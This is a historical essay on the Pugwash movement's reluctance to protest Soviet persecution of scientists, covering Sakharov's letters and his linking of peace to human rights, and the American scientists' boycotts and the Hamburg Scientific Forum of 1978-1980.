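In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer, 1994), Rotblat recalled that many of the Soviet scientists were officials who more or less presented the government's view, or Party members who followed its line. A few argued with everybody, including the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich, the physicists Igor Tamm and Pyotr Kapitsa, and the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev. Looking back, he was amazed that the authorities had let them come. He supposed that Moscow wanted a real debate and knew the West would look down on a delegation made up only of "party hacks".

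Talking to officials could also be worthwhile. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a physicist with high political office, defended Soviet anti-missile defences at a meeting in India in the mid-1960s. His Western colleagues argued that such defences would only make both sides build more offensive weapons. Rotblat recalled that when they met again in Venice, Millionshchikov asked for further details. It seemed clear to them that he had tried the argument on the generals at home and needed answers to their objections. He later accepted it completely. People who believed they had seen the meetings change his mind would naturally be very careful not to endanger them.

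The KGB also had people at the meetings. Rotblat said that he and his colleagues knew who they were, and gave Pavlichenko as an example. At the first conference, in 1957, Pavlichenko acted as interpreter, and the Russian-born editor Eugene Rabinowitch noticed that he was changing what the speakers said. In 1981 the Council claimed to know nothing about Canada's security grounds for excluding him. If its members already knew what Rotblat later said he had known, the Council was not being very frank.

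Rotblat recalled that Emelyanov convened a working group at a Pugwash meeting in 1973 and signed its statement, but a KGB man who had arrived late more or less forced him to withdraw his name. Rotblat did not think Emelyanov ever got over the humiliation. He added that the Soviet side feared a document that openly contradicted its policy much more than the discussion itself.

Defenders of Pugwash's reticence have a serious moral argument. Soviet participants could speak frankly because the discussions were private. If Pugwash publicly attacked Moscow, they would have to disown the attack or endorse it and risk losing their posts or their permission to travel. On this view, Pugwash should not protect one group of Soviet scientists by exposing another. Nobody at Rehovot made quite this argument. The German physicist Klaus Gottstein came closest when he wrote that colleagues in socialist countries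 had to work for trust "without violating the rules of the society" around them. The rest is a reconstruction from Rotblat's later stories.

When Spencer asked whether the outspoken scientists ever got into trouble, Rotblat answered "Not directly". Some people stopped coming to meetings, and he presumed it was because they had spoken out. Patricia Lindop, a British participant, wanted Pugwash to choose scientists whose standing made them relatively invulnerable to political pressure. Caution was reasonable, since Sakharov's standing had not saved him from exile in Gorky.

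But Emelyanov got into trouble because his name was on a document. Western participants could have signed a protest themselves and left their Soviet colleagues free to say they had no part in it. Rotblat accepted that Pugwashites could join mass movements against the arms race as individuals, and signing a letter about a prisoner is a smaller step than that. The defenders could answer that newspapers would have attributed such a letter to Pugwash if its president or director-general had signed it. That is a good reason for those two to be careful, but it applies much less to other participants.

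### Private appeals

Calogero had little patience with demands that Pugwash "go public". The most it could expect was "a few headlines in a few newspapers", which he thought ridiculously little compared with what discreet contacts could do. He was writing about influence on world affairs in general, and none of the Rehovot authors applied the point to prisoners, but a defender of Pugwash's reticence easily can. Officials dislike giving way under public pressure, whereas a private request lets them free someone without losing face. Publicity takes that option away, so a scientist who wants results should ask quietly.

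The best evidence that anyone in Pugwash did so for Sakharov is a few sentences in which Rotblat told Spencer that Pugwash had tried to bring Sakharov to its meetings, that "we protested when he was sent to Gorky", and that they exchanged letters with him there. Rotblat did not say who protested, to whom or in what form. He was speaking some fourteen years after the event, and in the same answer he moved between the exile of 1980 and the press campaign of 1973. Since the April 1980 newsletter reports no protest, he may have been remembering a private letter, or something members did in their own names. He did not claim that the protest achieved anything, and said that while Sakharov was in Gorky "we couldn't do anything at all".

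Defenders can fairly say that quiet appeals leave few records, and that boasting about one would make the next less likely to succeed. But Pugwash officers who had never made an appeal could offer the same defence, so it is not evidence that any appeals were made.

Asking privately also does not rule out speaking publicly, so Pugwash's defenders must argue that a public statement would have ruined the private appeal. Kaplan did not assume such a conflict on other subjects. He wrote in his January 1980 editorial that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Vietnam war and the arguments over anti-missile defences, Pugwash had tried to influence decisions at the highest level and inform the public at the same time.

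## Sakharov's case against Pugwash's silence

Sakharov wrote to Pugwash twice, in 1975 and 1982. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper listed in the programme for a July 2026 joint meeting of European and American historians of science, treats the letters as a critique of both Soviet science diplomacy and Pugwash itself. According to its abstract, Sakharov asked for equal standards for both superpowers, the defence of human rights and protection for persecuted scientists. He gave his reasons more fully in his Nobel lecture, an essay and several open letters.

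### The two letters

Less is known about the 1975 letter than the 1982 one. The abstract does not separate the requests made in the two letters, and it is unclear how the 1975 letter was sent, who received it or whether anyone replied. Sakharov still lived in Moscow then and could meet foreigners, so sending a letter abroad would have been much easier for him than it was later.

The Russian text of Sakharov's 1982 letter, *Appeal addressed to scientists and participants of the Pugwash Conference*, is in the samizdat archive of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, an American-funded broadcaster that collected writings Soviet citizens circulated without the censor's permission. The catalogue record describes the letter as a request to discuss his thoughts on peace and disarmament, and shows that it appeared in the archive's published series for 1982. He was evidently asking Pugwash for a hearing,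 which suggests he did not want its meetings to stop.

According to the abstract of *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, Sakharov's letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada and arrived in the West only months later. That meeting was almost certainly the commemoration held in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on 16 July 1982. Theodore Hesburgh, a Catholic priest and president of the University of Notre Dame, spoke there, and the typescript of his address gives the place and date (Hesburgh, 1982). Pugwash also marked its twenty-fifth anniversary at the Warsaw conference in August, only six weeks later. The letter probably missed that meeting too, so Pugwash can hardly be blamed for ignoring it at either one.

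Hesburgh told the audience in Nova Scotia that he had spent thirty years working against poverty, hunger, disease and the denial of human rights. In November 1981 he had suddenly realised that all these problems would be irrelevant if a nuclear war left nobody alive, and he had turned most of his efforts to preventing one. Sakharov would have agreed about the danger, but his letter would have given the audience a reason to think that human rights were part of the solution.

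Bonner probably carried the letter out of Gorky, although its route is not documented. In the memoirs excerpted as *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, Sakharov recalled that she took his new pages to Moscow once or twice a month and sent them on to relatives in the United States. He said he could not yet reveal how she managed it.

Neither the abstract nor the catalogue mentions a reply. Rotblat later told an interviewer that Pugwash had exchanged letters with Sakharov in Gorky, so somebody may have answered privately, though the answer might not have reached him. In *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (1983), a pamphlet of his writings from the International League for Human Rights, Sakharov says the deputy prosecutor in Gorky read him rules that prohibited all correspondence with foreigners, even about science.

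Pugwash's participants had been talking about Sakharov. The January 1982 Pugwash newsletter reported that people at the December workshops had exchanged views on "sensitive issues outside the agenda", in closed sessions or individual conversations. Its three examples were martial law in Poland, Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights and "the Sakharov fast". The newsletter report is better evidence of private discussion than Rotblat's recollection years later, because Pugwash printed it within weeks. But it does not show who brought up the fast, or whether anyone asked a Soviet participant to do something about it.

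### What a Soviet delegate's agreement was worth

Sakharov's main complaint in 1982 was that Soviet delegates came to Pugwash as "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine" (quoted in *Two Letters to the Pugwash*). He thought this made the forum less valuable for discussing global security.

Part of the problem is that colleagues cannot tell what a scientist thinks if he has to follow his government's line. When a Soviet physicist in that position supports a proposal for a test ban, his Western colleagues learn that Moscow finds it acceptable, or at least harmless. They do not learn whether he has examined the proposal and thinks it would work. An American physicist is free to contradict his government, so his support is better evidence that the proposal is sound. A joint statement then looks like the shared judgment of two groups of experts, although only one group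 was free to judge.

Hesburgh unintentionally gave an example in Nova Scotia. In February 1982 he had helped bring leaders of several national science academies to Vienna, including the vice-president of the Soviet Academy. After three days they agreed unanimously on the scale of the nuclear threat and on steps to reduce it. Their agreement was useful evidence that Moscow would not object to the text, but much weaker evidence of what Soviet scientists thought.

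Sakharov knew first-hand how little independence the Soviet Academy had. His *Open Letter to the President of the Academy of Sciences* (Sakharov, 1980) describes how he asked the Academy's Presidium, or governing board, to help him attend the general meeting that March, as the by-laws entitled him to do. The Presidium answered, "Your participation in the General Meeting is not anticipated." On the evening before the meeting he went to Gorky station to help his mother-in-law with her suitcases, and KGB agents would not let him onto the Moscow train. He accused the Presidium of letting him keep his membership while the KGB took away the rights that came with it. He wrote that scientists now had such responsibility for the fate of the world that they had to stay independent of bureaucratic institutions, "especially the secret police". Because the Academy let the KGB decide who attended its own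 meetings, it could not promise Pugwash independent delegates.

Rotblat remembered many Soviet participants in a similar way but drew the opposite conclusion, that an official with access to the leadership was worth persuading. He also remembered some who were outspoken, so the term "functionaries" was too sweeping, at least for the earlier years.

Sakharov's criticism is therefore stronger against Pugwash's joint statements than against its conversations, because a delegate who could not speak his mind could still carry a message home. This supports holding the meetings, but it also supports bringing up the prisoners, since a loyal official would have reported the complaint to Moscow. Such loyalty also weakens the argument that criticism would have endangered Soviet participants. The authorities had less reason to suspect a reliable official of encouraging a Western protest than an outspoken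 physicist.

### Why he tied peace to human rights

Sakharov opened his Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (Sakharov, 1975), by saying that nobody could achieve any of the three goals in its title while ignoring the other two. He said international trust, disarmament and security were inconceivable without an open society, in which people could publish, travel, get information and choose which country to live in.

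In his 1980 open letter, Sakharov called preventing thermonuclear war the most important problem and said it must take "absolute priority over all other issues". The Pugwash Council took nearly the same position at Banff. Sakharov, however, immediately listed what preventing war would involve, including the unconditional observance of civil and political rights alongside disarmament. Unlike the Council, he thought this connection between rights and preventing war obliged people to defend particular victims.

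Sakharov gave several reasons for the connection, some stronger than others. The most practical concerns inspection. In the Nobel lecture he proposed that governments first declare their military strength, from nuclear warheads to the number of people liable for service. They would then remove either side's advantage in each region or type of force, and finally all make proportional cuts at the same time. The scheme depends on declarations that other countries can believe. Sakharov wanted international groups to inspect them, and said this presupposed "greater social openness". Inspectors can visit only a limited number of sites, but in an open country journalists, political opponents and unhappy employees may expose what the inspectors miss.

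Sakharov gave another reason in *The social responsibility of scientists*, an essay that Physics Today published in June 1981. He argued that free opinion, information and movement force leaders to answer for what they do, which he believed would make mistakes such as the invasion of Afghanistan impossible. That was too optimistic, since the United States had a free press and competitive elections and still fought for years in Vietnam. Even so, accountability might make such wars harder to start or easier to end, which would matter for security.

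Sakharov also thought that keeping promises about human rights was a test of good faith. In a text in *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, he called complete fulfilment of the Soviet Union's obligations under the Helsinki Final Act and the United Nations covenants "a condition for being able to trust the signature of the USSR". But a government may break one kind of promise and keep another. The Soviet leaders saw free speech as a threat to their power, whereas a missile treaty also restrained the Americans, so they had reasons other than honesty to keep the treaty. Their record on Helsinki was most worrying for agreements that outsiders could not check.

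### What free scientists owed the others

Sakharov's 1981 essay comes closest to answering Pugwash's silence directly. Physics Today printed it to mark his sixtieth birthday, with tributes from President Ronald Reagan and the physicists I. I. Rabi and Sidney Drell. It begins with a claim any Pugwashite would have liked, that scientists form "the one real worldwide community which exists today". Sakharov argued that scientists outside totalitarian countries were better informed and freer than most people, and that this freedom brought responsibility. By defending persecuted colleagues, and anyone else whose rights had been violated, they would confirm that scientists really were an international community.

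Sakharov then named seventeen scientists, whom he described as only a few of those imprisoned or exiled. They included Anatoly Shcharansky, Viktor Brailovsky and the chemist Juri Kukk, who had recently died in a labour camp. The magazine came out about two months before the Banff conference, so Pugwash's leaders could not reasonably have said that they didn't know whom to mention, though they could still have disagreed about whether to protest.

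Sakharov wanted his colleagues to use both publicity and diplomacy, and thought that in some cases it was right to break off scientific contacts. He doubted that Soviet leaders saw most of the appeals they were sent, or that they wanted to. He therefore considered personal interventions by Western officials who met their Soviet counterparts particularly important, and asked scientists to press for them. This is a good argument for quiet diplomacy, which Pugwash had the contacts to carry out, but Sakharov saw private requests and public protest as complementary.

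Sakharov's essay also appeared that year in the American quarterly *Partisan Review*, as *The Responsibility of Scientists* (Sakharov, 1981). He did not expect every Soviet scientist to become a dissident. Near the end he praised Orlov and others for their sacrifices, then wrote sympathetically of colleagues in totalitarian countries who lacked the strength for such a struggle but still tried to behave honestly. He directed most of his demands at people who could speak at little risk to themselves.

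Sakharov's demand for equal standards is hard to apply because equal restraint would meet it as well as equal criticism. Sakharov wanted every government to be open to criticism, while Calogero proposed that Pugwash show restraint towards all of them. Pugwash's practice matched neither approach.

Equal standards need not produce equal criticism. If one government jails people for monitoring an international agreement and another does not, a fair statement will be more critical of the first. A committee that needs both sides' consent will find it very hard to publish such a statement, even if every member privately thinks it is accurate. Sakharov wrote mostly about Soviet abuses. He explained that he knew most about those, and that serious violations occurred in other countries too.

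### Arms talks without conditions

Unlike some who agreed with him that peace and human rights were connected, Sakharov opposed withholding arms talks until Moscow behaved better. In December 1975, while Bonner collected his Nobel Prize in Oslo, he stood vigil in Vilnius at the trial of his friend Sergei Kovalev, a biologist. In a statement he issued there, which Drell quoted in his birthday tribute, Sakharov said it was absolutely unacceptable to make conduct on human rights a precondition for disarmament negotiations. The statement ended: "Disarmament must have first priority."

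The timing of this statement was particularly inconvenient. A court was about to send Sakharov's friend to a labour camp for seven years, and the world's press was unusually interested in anything Sakharov said.

He held to this view in exile. Soviet representatives told foreigners that he opposed the SALT II treaty. He replied, in a text reprinted in *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, that he supported it as a necessary stage in disarmament. He supported it even though the American government had by then put off ratifying it because of the invasion of Afghanistan, which he had been exiled for opposing.

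So he rejected linkage for arms talks but accepted it for ordinary scientific exchange. These positions are consistent because cancelling a chemist's visit to Moscow only deprives both sides of some scientific knowledge, whereas cancelling arms talks may make a war more likely. Pugwash's meetings were both scientific contacts and arms talks, and Sakharov's letters suggest that he wanted the participants to keep meeting and to talk about the persecuted scientists when they did.

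His views on weapons did not fully match those of either camp. In the 1981 essay he wrote that disarmament was possible only on the basis of strategic parity, a rough balance of military strength. He wanted agreements against the first use of nuclear weapons, but only after the two sides had balanced their conventional forces and "totalitarian expansion" had ended. *Partisan Review* took this to mean that nuclear negotiations had to wait for parity. *Misreading Sakharov* (1982), a letter to the editor, objected that Sakharov had specifically defined parity in terms of conventional arms. The letter was right about the ban on first use, but Sakharov had also tied disarmament in general to strategic parity. He was most likely describing what a stable agreement would need to contain, since his support for SALT II is hard to reconcile with a refusal to negotiate before the forces were equal.

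He returned to the dangers of nuclear war in *The Danger of Thermonuclear War* (Sakharov, 1983), an open letter to Drell of about 7,000 words in the journal Foreign Affairs. Drell advised the American government on security and was an outspoken supporter of arms control, according to *Sakharov speaks from exile on nuclear-arms issues*, a report in Physics Today. Sakharov told him that his warnings about nuclear war were "very close to my heart". Sakharov evidently thought that arms control was worth discussing in detail with a Western physicist while the Soviet Union was still closed and he was still in Gorky.

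One later remark by Sakharov sounds more like a precondition for arms talks. In February 1987, two months after his release, he spoke to Soviet and foreign delegates at an international peace forum in Moscow and called for freedom of speech, travel and emigration. The Los Angeles Times report, *Sakharov Links Human Rights to Arms Cuts* (1987), paraphrased him as saying that wider civil liberties were essential to create the trust the superpowers needed before they could negotiate nuclear agreements. Taken literally, this was wrong, since they had already negotiated several. It also differs from what he had said in Vilnius, unless he was predicting that talks would fail without more trust rather than refusing to support them until it existed.

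Sakharov agreed to speak at the forum, a semi-official Soviet event, where he praised Gorbachev for his greater openness but still raised human rights. According to Time's *Of Arms and Reforms*, he gave three speeches there, which also covered American–Soviet relations and the arms race. Raising human rights at such an event was close to what he had wanted from Pugwash, although it was far easier to do under Gorbachev than it would have been in 1982.

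### Treaties with a closed state

The obvious objection to Sakharov's thesis is that the Soviet Union signed arms treaties, and observed important parts of them, while still a closed society. In an autobiographical note in *Andrei Sakharov From Exile*, Sakharov recalled promoting one of them, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. At that time the country had no free press and had not yet promised at Helsinki to respect human rights.

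The 1963 test ban treaty left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The missile agreements of the 1970s were similarly limited, mostly to launchers and other large objects that each side could count by satellite. A closed society could sign these treaties because the other side could check compliance without entering the country or trusting anyone in it.

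Biological weapons were different. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992. A weapons laboratory is hard to tell from a vaccine plant by satellite, and a Soviet biologist who wanted to expose the programme had no newspaper to go to. This is the best evidence for Sakharov's view, and it comes from a field in which Pugwash was particularly active. Outsiders would also have found it very hard to check the Soviet declaration on nerve gas that Kaplan had asked for.

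A defender of Sakharov can therefore rightly say that deeper disarmament needed openness, even if the early treaties did not. But a state can admit foreign military inspectors and still jail its critics. In September 1986, while Sakharov was still in Gorky, the Soviet government accepted foreign inspection of its military activities in an agreement among thirty-five states in Stockholm.

The treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, which required much more intrusive inspections, followed in December 1987. By then Sakharov was home and the authorities had released many other political prisoners. The timing fits his belief that peace and human rights advance together, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that Gorbachev wanted both for his own reasons.

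## The case for withholding cooperation, and how the boycotts worked

Sakharov opposed making arms talks depend on human rights, but he thought scientists could sometimes be right to break off ordinary exchanges. From the mid-1970s a growing number of American scientists did so. Some refused to visit the Soviet Union or receive Soviet guests, and in 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint meetings with the Soviet Academy.

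Their first argument was that cooperation is voluntary. In September 1973, during the press campaign against Sakharov, the National Academy's president, the biochemist Philip Handler, cabled his Soviet counterpart, Mstislav Keldysh. He warned that the two countries' new agreements on science depended entirely on the goodwill of American scientists and institutions, and that he could hardly imagine them succeeding if the authorities silenced Sakharov. The cable is in *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), the U.S. House of Representatives' record of a congressional hearing held nine days after the KGB seized Sakharov.

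Withholding cooperation would put pressure on the Soviet government only if it wanted that cooperation. The physicists who organised the largest boycott were confident that it did. Sessler (1995), one of the organisers, wrote in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* that the Soviet Union clearly needed international cooperation to keep its science and technology first-rate.

Valentin Turchin thought that protests without a boycott were worse than useless. He was a physicist turned computer scientist who had led Amnesty International's Moscow group before he emigrated. In testimony published by the Federation of American Scientists, he argued that Soviet leaders ignored all appeals and that "verbal exercises will only amuse and encourage them". He wanted measures that hurt because he believed that the moderates in the Kremlin were simply the officials who feared a Western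 reaction, and that a mild response weakened them. He gave no evidence about particular officials.

### Adopting a colleague

Turchin had introduced the Federation to Sakharov, and its director, Jeremy Stone, met Sakharov in Moscow in November 1975. In a March 1976 newsletter editorial, reprinted in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the Federation proposed that an American scientist "adopt" a foreign colleague who had suffered an injustice. The scientist would tell the colleague's government that he refused to take part in one or more kinds of exchange until it put the injustice right. The Federation suggested calling the participants "the American refuseniks".

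The editorial proposed that each refusal be in proportion to the offence and concern a problem that a government could solve without changing its whole character. The proposal was not meant to reduce scientific exchange in general. Each scientist would choose his own case, inside or outside the Soviet Union. The method suited refuseniks best, but it could also work for a political prisoner if the scientist asked only for his release.

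The Association for Computing Machinery went further in 1977, when it resolved not to cooperate with or co-sponsor any meeting in the Soviet Union. The policy grew out of its defence of the computer scientists Turchin and, later, Shcharansky. The association was still following it in January 1980.

### The refusals over Orlov

In May 1978, the month of Yuri Orlov's trial, six American nuclear physicists postponed a visit to eight Soviet research centres. Bromley, Feshbach, Garvey and colleagues (1978) explained the decision to the centres' directors in *Soviet boycott by US physicists over Orlov*. They wrote with obvious regret and stressed their high regard for Soviet scientists, but said that Soviet repression, most recently against Orlov, had so angered the Americans who would be most useful in joint projects that a visit would serve little purpose.

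The six hoped to resume the visits once an "open and free atmosphere" had returned, but left it unclear who would decide when it had. They did not demand Orlov's release. Other groups of American physicists also cancelled or postponed trips because of his imprisonment.

That summer Sessler and other physicists in Berkeley, California, founded Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, which later added Sakharov's name and is best known as SOS. The group had no money, so its members used their personal credit cards to bring Shcharansky's wife, Avital, to the United States. More than 5,000 people came to a rally in Berkeley with her and the folk singer Joan Baez.

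SOS then asked American scientists to join a moratorium, a pledge to suspend their cooperation with the Soviet Union. By 1979 more than 2,400 had signed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that they included 13 Nobel laureates, 113 members of the National Academy and a quarter of the faculty at the California Institute of Technology.

Signers could choose how much to give up. Most promised to "withhold all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union until Orlov and Shcharansky are released". Others kept the option of joining existing exchange programmes, but said they would avoid international conferences in the Soviet Union, oppose any expansion of exchanges and campaign against the transfer of advanced technology. The total therefore combines different commitments. Because it counts promises rather than cancelled trips, it also includes any signers who had no plans to visit the Soviet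 Union and so gave up very little.

Soviet radio and *Pravda* denounced the signers. The Secretariat of the Communist Party's Central Committee, whose members included Mikhail Gorbachev, commissioned the *Pravda* article, according to the Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records*, an archive guide that SOS chairman Morris Pripstein helped revise. The Soviet leadership had evidently noticed the boycott, but the article is no sign that it was considering a concession.

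### The boycotts of 1980

On 31 January 1980 the Federation of American Scientists announced that it had adopted Sakharov, and it devoted its March newsletter to him. It had never before suggested that scientists in general take up one person's case. Scientists who agreed declared their intention of "refusing to participate in official bilateral scientific exchange with the Soviet government" until Sakharov was released from internal exile. The refusal covered both receiving official Soviet visitors and travelling to Moscow.

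The Federation exempted personal contacts, the exchange of scientific papers, and talks on war and peace. It counted the Pugwash conferences among these talks, as Rotblat said. But it did not expect those who went to keep quiet, and it saw value in having some scientists "go and complain, even as others refuse to go and complain".

To show how much support the pledge had, the Federation polled 1,280 members of the National Academy. About 260 replied within eight days. Three-quarters of them chose the pledge, and half were also willing to call for an end to federally funded exchange until the authorities released Sakharov. The boycott thus had many distinguished supporters, but the views of most members remained unknown, because four-fifths had not answered and people who felt strongly were probably quicker to reply.

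The National Academy's council had the results when it met on 25 February. It voted 10 to 3 to suspend all joint symposia, seminars and workshops with the Soviet Academy, and any new projects, for six months. Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980), two news reports, gave Sakharov's exile as the reason. Some of the three who voted against apparently wanted tougher measures. The first meeting suspended was a conference on lasers at the University of Arizona, to which the organisers had invited 20 American and 15 Soviet scientists. Three others followed.

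The council set a date for reviewing the suspension of the meetings, and its acting chairman, Saunders Mac Lane, cabled the Soviet Academy expressing hope that circumstances would soon change. The council did not say that the meetings would resume if Sakharov returned to Moscow.

SOS meanwhile took its moratorium abroad, where nearly 1,000 French and Australian scientists had already made similar pledges. Philip Siegelman, of San Francisco State University, had the text of the new pledge printed in a political science journal. In Siegelman (1980), *Scientists and Engineers Pledge Moratorium on Behalf of Colleagues*, the signers promised not to visit the Soviet Union or "welcome Soviet scientists and engineers to our laboratories".

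The new moratorium was set to last for a fixed period, not until the prisoners were freed. It began on 12 May 1980, four years after Orlov and others founded the Moscow Helsinki Group, and would end when the Helsinki signatories finished their review conference in Madrid. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Scientists toughen stance on Soviet 'rights' violations* described it as a six-month moratorium. But the Madrid conference opened in November 1980 and did not close until September 1983, so the pledge, taken literally, committed signers for more than three years.

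Sessler put the number of signers at 7,900, while the Hoover Institution gives more than 8,000. Both counts cover 44 countries and come from the organisers or people close to them.

| Campaign | Who acted | What they withheld | Duration or condition | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adoption" method, 1976 | Individual American scientists | Whatever kind of exchange each one chose | Until the government put a named injustice right | No total known |
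| Postponed visits over Orlov, 1978 | American nuclear physicists | A visit to eight Soviet research centres | Until an "open and free atmosphere" returned | Six signed the letter |
| First SOS pledge, 1979 | Individual American scientists | All personal cooperation, or parts of it | For most signers, until Orlov and Shcharansky were free | More than 2,400 |
| Federation's adoption of Sakharov, 1980 | Individual American scientists | Official exchange with the Soviet government | Until Sakharov's release from exile | About 195 National Academy members in the first poll |
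| National Academy's suspension, 1980 | The Academy's council | Joint meetings and new projects | Six months, then a review | Council vote of 10 to 3; four meetings affected |
| Worldwide SOS moratorium, 1980 | Individual scientists in 44 countries | Visits to the Soviet Union and invitations to Soviet scientists | From 12 May 1980 to the end of the Madrid conference | 7,900 or more than 8,000 |

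### Personal refusals, institutions and governments

The SOS pledge bound only the scientists who signed it, but when the National Academy's council cancelled the Arizona conference, it also decided for any Americans who still wanted to meet their Soviet colleagues there. The council still left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. The Harvard Crimson quoted an Academy official as saying that the Academy was neither encouraging nor discouraging such trips. But when one scientist privately asked Handler what he would do in his position, Handler replied that he would not go.

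The American government was also cutting back cooperation, mainly in response to the invasion of Afghanistan. President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, said the government had postponed three high-level meetings, held back experimental power-generating equipment and begun reviewing every activity under 11 agreements with the Soviet Union. It would allow only low-level exchanges that were of specific scientific interest to the United States or served humanitarian purposes such as health.

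Freeing Sakharov would have ended the Federation's boycott, but it would not have addressed the American government's complaint about Afghanistan. If Soviet leaders thought that scientific exchange would remain suspended anyway, they had less reason to free him.

Few people in Washington separated Sakharov's exile from the invasion of Afghanistan. On 29 January Congressman George Brown introduced a resolution that condemned Soviet conduct and called for a one-year halt to non-essential official visits by Soviet scientists. According to a congressional memo, it was still unsettled in March whether the resolution should emphasise Sakharov or the invasion. Before Sakharov's exile, the Federation had polled 100 of its officials about Afghanistan. Twenty-seven per cent wanted an immediate halt to government-funded exchange for a significant period, while 17 per cent wanted to keep science out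 of the matter altogether.

The boycotts' supporters thought that personal refusals carried more weight because nobody had ordered them. Max Gottesman of the Committee of Concerned Scientists told the U.S. House hearing that a grassroots movement would show the Soviet authorities that neither the government nor a scientific society had imposed the protest. Handler also preferred Moscow to hear from individuals. A State Department official told The Harvard Crimson that the Soviets expected a strong response from the government but "look more seriously" at protests from scientists.

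Individuals could also act without Soviet consent. John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, wanted scientists to monitor restrictions on their colleagues' freedom, ideally through the International Council of Scientific Unions. But Soviet members sat on most of its committees and might block anything effective, so he thought volunteers would have to do the monitoring. Pugwash's leadership had the same difficulty with public statements, and the boycotters avoided it by acting in their own names.

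### Going to Hamburg

The Helsinki Final Act had called for a meeting of leading scientists from the signatory states. The meeting, known as the Scientific Forum, opened in Hamburg on 18 February 1980, less than four weeks after Sakharov was exiled to Gorky.

Turchin had already urged Western scientists to boycott the Hamburg Forum. In a letter printed in *Physics Today* that January, he argued that it should not be held while Orlov and the other Helsinki monitors were in prison. He wrote that even a mild resolution about a prisoner was a gain at an ordinary scientific conference, because the conference had another purpose. But he argued that the Forum was a political event meant to continue the Helsinki process, so attending meant accepting how Moscow was carrying it out. He predicted that the protesters would fail to get an adequate response and that Soviet newspapers would dismiss them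 as a handful of enemies of détente.

Handler, who was to lead the American delegation, answered in the same issue. He wrote that the Soviet scientists in the room would know what their colleagues had said to them, whatever the newspapers printed. He welcomed other people's refusals to join exchanges because they gave him more leverage when he brought up the prisoners. But he rejected a general boycott: "If we stop talking, we will have given up." He also thought it self-defeating to make the whole relationship between the two countries depend on a single issue.

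He was as blunt in Hamburg as he had promised. In his opening speech he named Shcharansky, Orlov, the biologist Sergei Kovalev and two refuseniks, Aleksander Lerner and Naum Meiman. He told the delegates that thousands of American scientists were refusing to work with the Soviet Union and warned that exchanges would "dissolve in bitterness and anger" if nothing changed. He said "the cost of silence is the abandonment of human rights". He ended by reading a passage on intellectual freedom and only then naming its author, Sakharov.

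The head of the Italian delegation told his Soviet colleagues that he could not return to Rome and say nobody had discussed the dissidents because they were not on the agenda. The Soviet delegates wanted to keep to the agenda, which covered energy, food, medicine and cities. They and the East Germans argued that full freedom of exchange would be possible only after complete disarmament, Nature reported.

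The delegates finished at five in the morning on 3 March, after an all-night session. According to a *Chemical and Engineering News* report reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives record, the Western scientists preferred no agreement to one that left out human rights, and the Soviet delegation apparently had orders to return with an agreement. Soviet-bloc delegates fought over every word and then gave way. In the final document, all 35 delegations accepted that respect for human rights was "one of the foundations" of better relations between states and of scientific cooperation.

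The document did not mention Sakharov or any other prisoner, and in that respect was no bolder than the statement the Pugwash Council issued at Banff the following year. But 49 Western delegates from 12 national delegations also cabled Brezhnev, "speaking for ourselves as individual scientists", to ask him to let Sakharov and his family return to Moscow or leave the country. They sent a copy to the president of the Soviet Academy. The Soviet delegates did not have to approve the cable or take any part in it. Participants at a Pugwash conference could have sent a similar one.

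Klaus Gottstein, the German physicist who ran the Forum and later took part in Pugwash's discussions at Rehovot, called it a success because everyone had stayed and there was a final statement. But in his closing speech, Handler called his pride in the result "modest indeed" and regretted that the delegates had not properly discussed the problems that had brought many of them to Hamburg.

Turchin had underestimated what Western delegates could get, though he wrote before Sakharov's exile had hardened their attitude. He was right that the meeting would probably produce general language while the Helsinki monitors stayed in prison. But a boycott would have produced no document, and Handler could not have confronted senior Soviet scientists with the prisoners' names. The Soviet side also wanted an agreement, which the delegates who went could withhold because they were ready to leave without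 one.

### Objections to the boycotts

Many scientists disliked boycotts on principle. Research depends on sharing results and criticism, and scientists had long tried to keep doing so when their governments quarrelled. Sessler recalled that the SOS organisers, too, started the moratorium "with much misgiving and discussion" because it was so contrary to scientific tradition.

Supporters replied that the exchange they were suspending was already far from free. Paul Flory, a Nobel-winning chemist who signed the Federation's pledge, said that cooperation should take place only if scientists could talk without secret police watching, organisers chose participants for their scientific work, and governments let invited people accept. The Soviet authorities often failed to meet these conditions. In December 1979 Yuri Golfand, a refusenik physicist in Moscow, wrote to an American colleague that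 deliveries of *Physical Review Letters*, a weekly journal, resembled a random process and that he had received only seven issues all year.

This reply is strongest against official programmes, in which the Soviet authorities could choose the participants and exclude people like Golfand. It is a weaker reason for refusing private contact, because if too little was already reaching Golfand, fewer visits would make his position worse.

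Boycotts could therefore isolate the people they were meant to help. John Parmentola and Bernard Cooper, two American physicists who visited refuseniks in Moscow in February 1979, reported that without the journal these scientists had to rely on infrequent visits from Western colleagues. SOS let its signers keep up personal communication with Soviet scientists "in the interests of promoting human rights and world peace". But signers of the 1980 pledge had promised not to visit, and Soviet officials could intercept their letters.

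The organisers' best answer was that leading dissidents supported them. Within weeks of the first moratorium, SOS received a smuggled letter from Sakharov and Meiman, written on behalf of many dissidents and strongly praising the American action. This description of the letter comes from Sessler, who was hardly a neutral witness, but it agrees with the 1980 pledge, in which SOS publicly claimed Sakharov's support, and with Sakharov's own 1981 essay. Meiman's support is particularly telling because, as a mathematician and refusenik, he stood to lose visitors himself. Still, the two men could not know what every isolated scientist wanted, and some may have preferred visits to a gesture of protest.

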